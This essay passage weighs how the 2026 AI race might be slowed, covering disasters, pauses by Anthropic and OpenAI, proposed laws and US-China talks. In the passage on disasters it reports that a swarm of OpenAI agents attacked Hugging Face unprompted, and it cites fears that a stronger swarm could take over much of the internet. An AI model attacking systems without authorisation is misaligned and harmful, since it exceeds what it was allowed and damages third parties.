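If investors lost faith in all the companies at once, growth would slow and capability could plateau for years. AI research went through such periods in the 1970s and the late 1980s and recovered both times. The remaining companies would still have their chips and a strong incentive to use them better than their rivals. Governments can also fund things that no investor would, as they did with nuclear weapons. Exhaustion could therefore plausibly cause a long pause, but it is unlikely to stop the race permanently.

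### Stopping after a disaster

A disaster could end the race if it killed most people or destroyed the industry. Smaller disasters have had mixed effects. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened both superpowers into setting up a hotline and banning nuclear tests above ground, but the world's stock of warheads more than doubled over the next 24 years. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, several countries stopped building nuclear power stations, while others continued. But electricity companies could switch to coal or gas, and they were not competing to build the most powerful reactors.

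A small AI disaster occurred in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The damage was slight, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives the attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

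Accidents can change what company leaders want, but accidents and attacks can also make competition fiercer. A government that is attacked by a rival's AI may decide it needs better AI to defend itself. A government that blames an accident on a careless company may conclude that a more careful company should develop more advanced AI first.

### What companies did in 2026

In January 2026, Amodei still thought slowing down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*. By September he was proposing to slow down. He had come to think that the danger was greater and that AI was speeding up its own development. Capability had not reached a ceiling in those eight months, and further gains were still worth having.

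He also thinks a slowdown would be more useful now than in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause. Models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he argues that one or two extra years of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators working within each company, limits on pace agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

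Daniel Eth, an AI safety researcher, wants AI progress to slow down but not stop. In a comment on the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", reproduced in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he compares AI development to a car. Pausing means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. He says nearly everyone who signed the letter still wants better chatbots, medicine and science.

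Rivals responded within hours. Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the industry should slow its pace and promised evaluators the same access, and that Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a good practice and others copy it to avoid losing recruits or customers. It worked for a promise that required little sacrifice. Even that promise has since weakened, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, because companies that let evaluators in still have trade secrets to protect.

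OpenAI went further in September and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company says the pause had a "real competitive cost" and complains that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. So a company can stop for a time while its rivals continue, but the complaint also shows how hard a longer pause would be, since restraint lasts only if each competitor can see what the others do.

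On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which is closer to a stopping point. The limits would rise as safety measures and human abilities improved, and a developer could pass each threshold only by showing that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI also says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. The technology itself would not make developers stop at these thresholds, so someone would have to set and enforce them. The proposal is also vague about how much smarter than people AI may become, which is the most important number.

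Amodei announced the same day, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to protect the weights better against theft and improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what people intend). Dozens of engineers had moved from capability work to safety and security, and more than a hundred other employees were following. As an experiment, Anthropic also adopted the 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones.

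Estimates of how much this slows the company down differ. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, estimates in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay to pretraining pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days. Research continues in the meantime, so the later training run can start from better methods. The project estimates that if Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait for every new model, it would delay a superhuman researcher by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

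These estimates come from a model whose predictions have been badly wrong before, but the reasoning behind them is sound. A competitor can't slow the frontier much without giving up most of its lead, unless the others slow down too. Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead. If a pause shortens that lead by two or three days, the world gains almost no time. If it shortens the lead by six weeks, the world gains six weeks, but Anthropic is left less than three weeks ahead.

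Outsiders also can't check Anthropic's account of the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that only Anthropic decides when its security work is finished. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and warned investors that safety measures could slow the company relative to its competitors. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. *Same Song, New Ticker* still accepts that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus is a legal risk, which is a fair reason to believe it and a better one than the essay itself.

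Anthropic's formal promises have moved in the other direction. An earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped this commitment in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Because companies in the field are only months apart, Anthropic will often lack such a lead, especially when the race is closest.

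The steps companies took alone in 2026 were all short, and the larger ones they proposed depend on other people. Anthropic first offered to slow down only if every rival did the same, which *Same Song, New Ticker* describes as a pledge that nobody would ever have to keep. That criticism is too harsh. A conditional offer makes sense for a company that would prefer a joint slowdown to a race but would lose by slowing alone, though someone still has to turn the offers into an agreement.

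### Law and its opponents

An agreement between the companies could be illegal, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Lawyers already advise AI companies on how to reduce this risk in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). Amodei therefore wants the American government to impose limits on everyone. He would make the wait a legal requirement and lengthen it to 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it further. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

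A law would solve the problem of one company pausing while its rivals continue, at least within the United States, because no American company could gain by ignoring it. But Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the plan depends entirely on the regulator, and that rules written for companies with large legal teams protect those companies from newcomers. Freedom Bunker, which reports his comments, also quotes a complaint that Google, which had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, was not slowing down at all.

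The main obstacle is President Trump, who said at the November summit that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he added that the technology had some bad elements that needed careful management. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the company that makes most AI chips, has long disagreed with Amodei. In June 2025 he said that he rejected almost everything Amodei says about AI, and argued that developers should make it safe by working in the open. Nvidia would also sell fewer chips in a slowdown. Huang resigned in November, but by early December an NDTV Profit headline reported his return.

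A slowdown may still be possible despite their opposition, since laws and presidents change. But their opposition shows that a race can continue even when the heads of two leading companies have asked for it to slow down.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American law would not bind Chinese companies. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the summit, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's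 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

None of this limits capability. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two countries still disagree about American restrictions on chip exports and that their leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December. A modest start does not rule out stronger agreements later, since the nuclear hotline of 1963 came nine years before the first agreement to limit missile launchers. But a similar delay would be much too long if the forecasts for 2027 are anywhere near right.

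Amodei and Lifland's group at the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about how much depends on China. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland's group thinks making them that small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. It wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If the talks failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race.

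Amodei wants an extra year or two, but his estimate of the US lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. Export controls, which he supports, might lengthen that lead. Otherwise the United States could not take the extra time alone and stay ahead, so his plan needs Chinese cooperation more than he admits.

Anthropic might not stop even if everyone else agreed to. Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first would disappear if China paused too. Zvi Mowshowitz has asked him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei's answer would show whether his company keeps developing AI because of rivalry.
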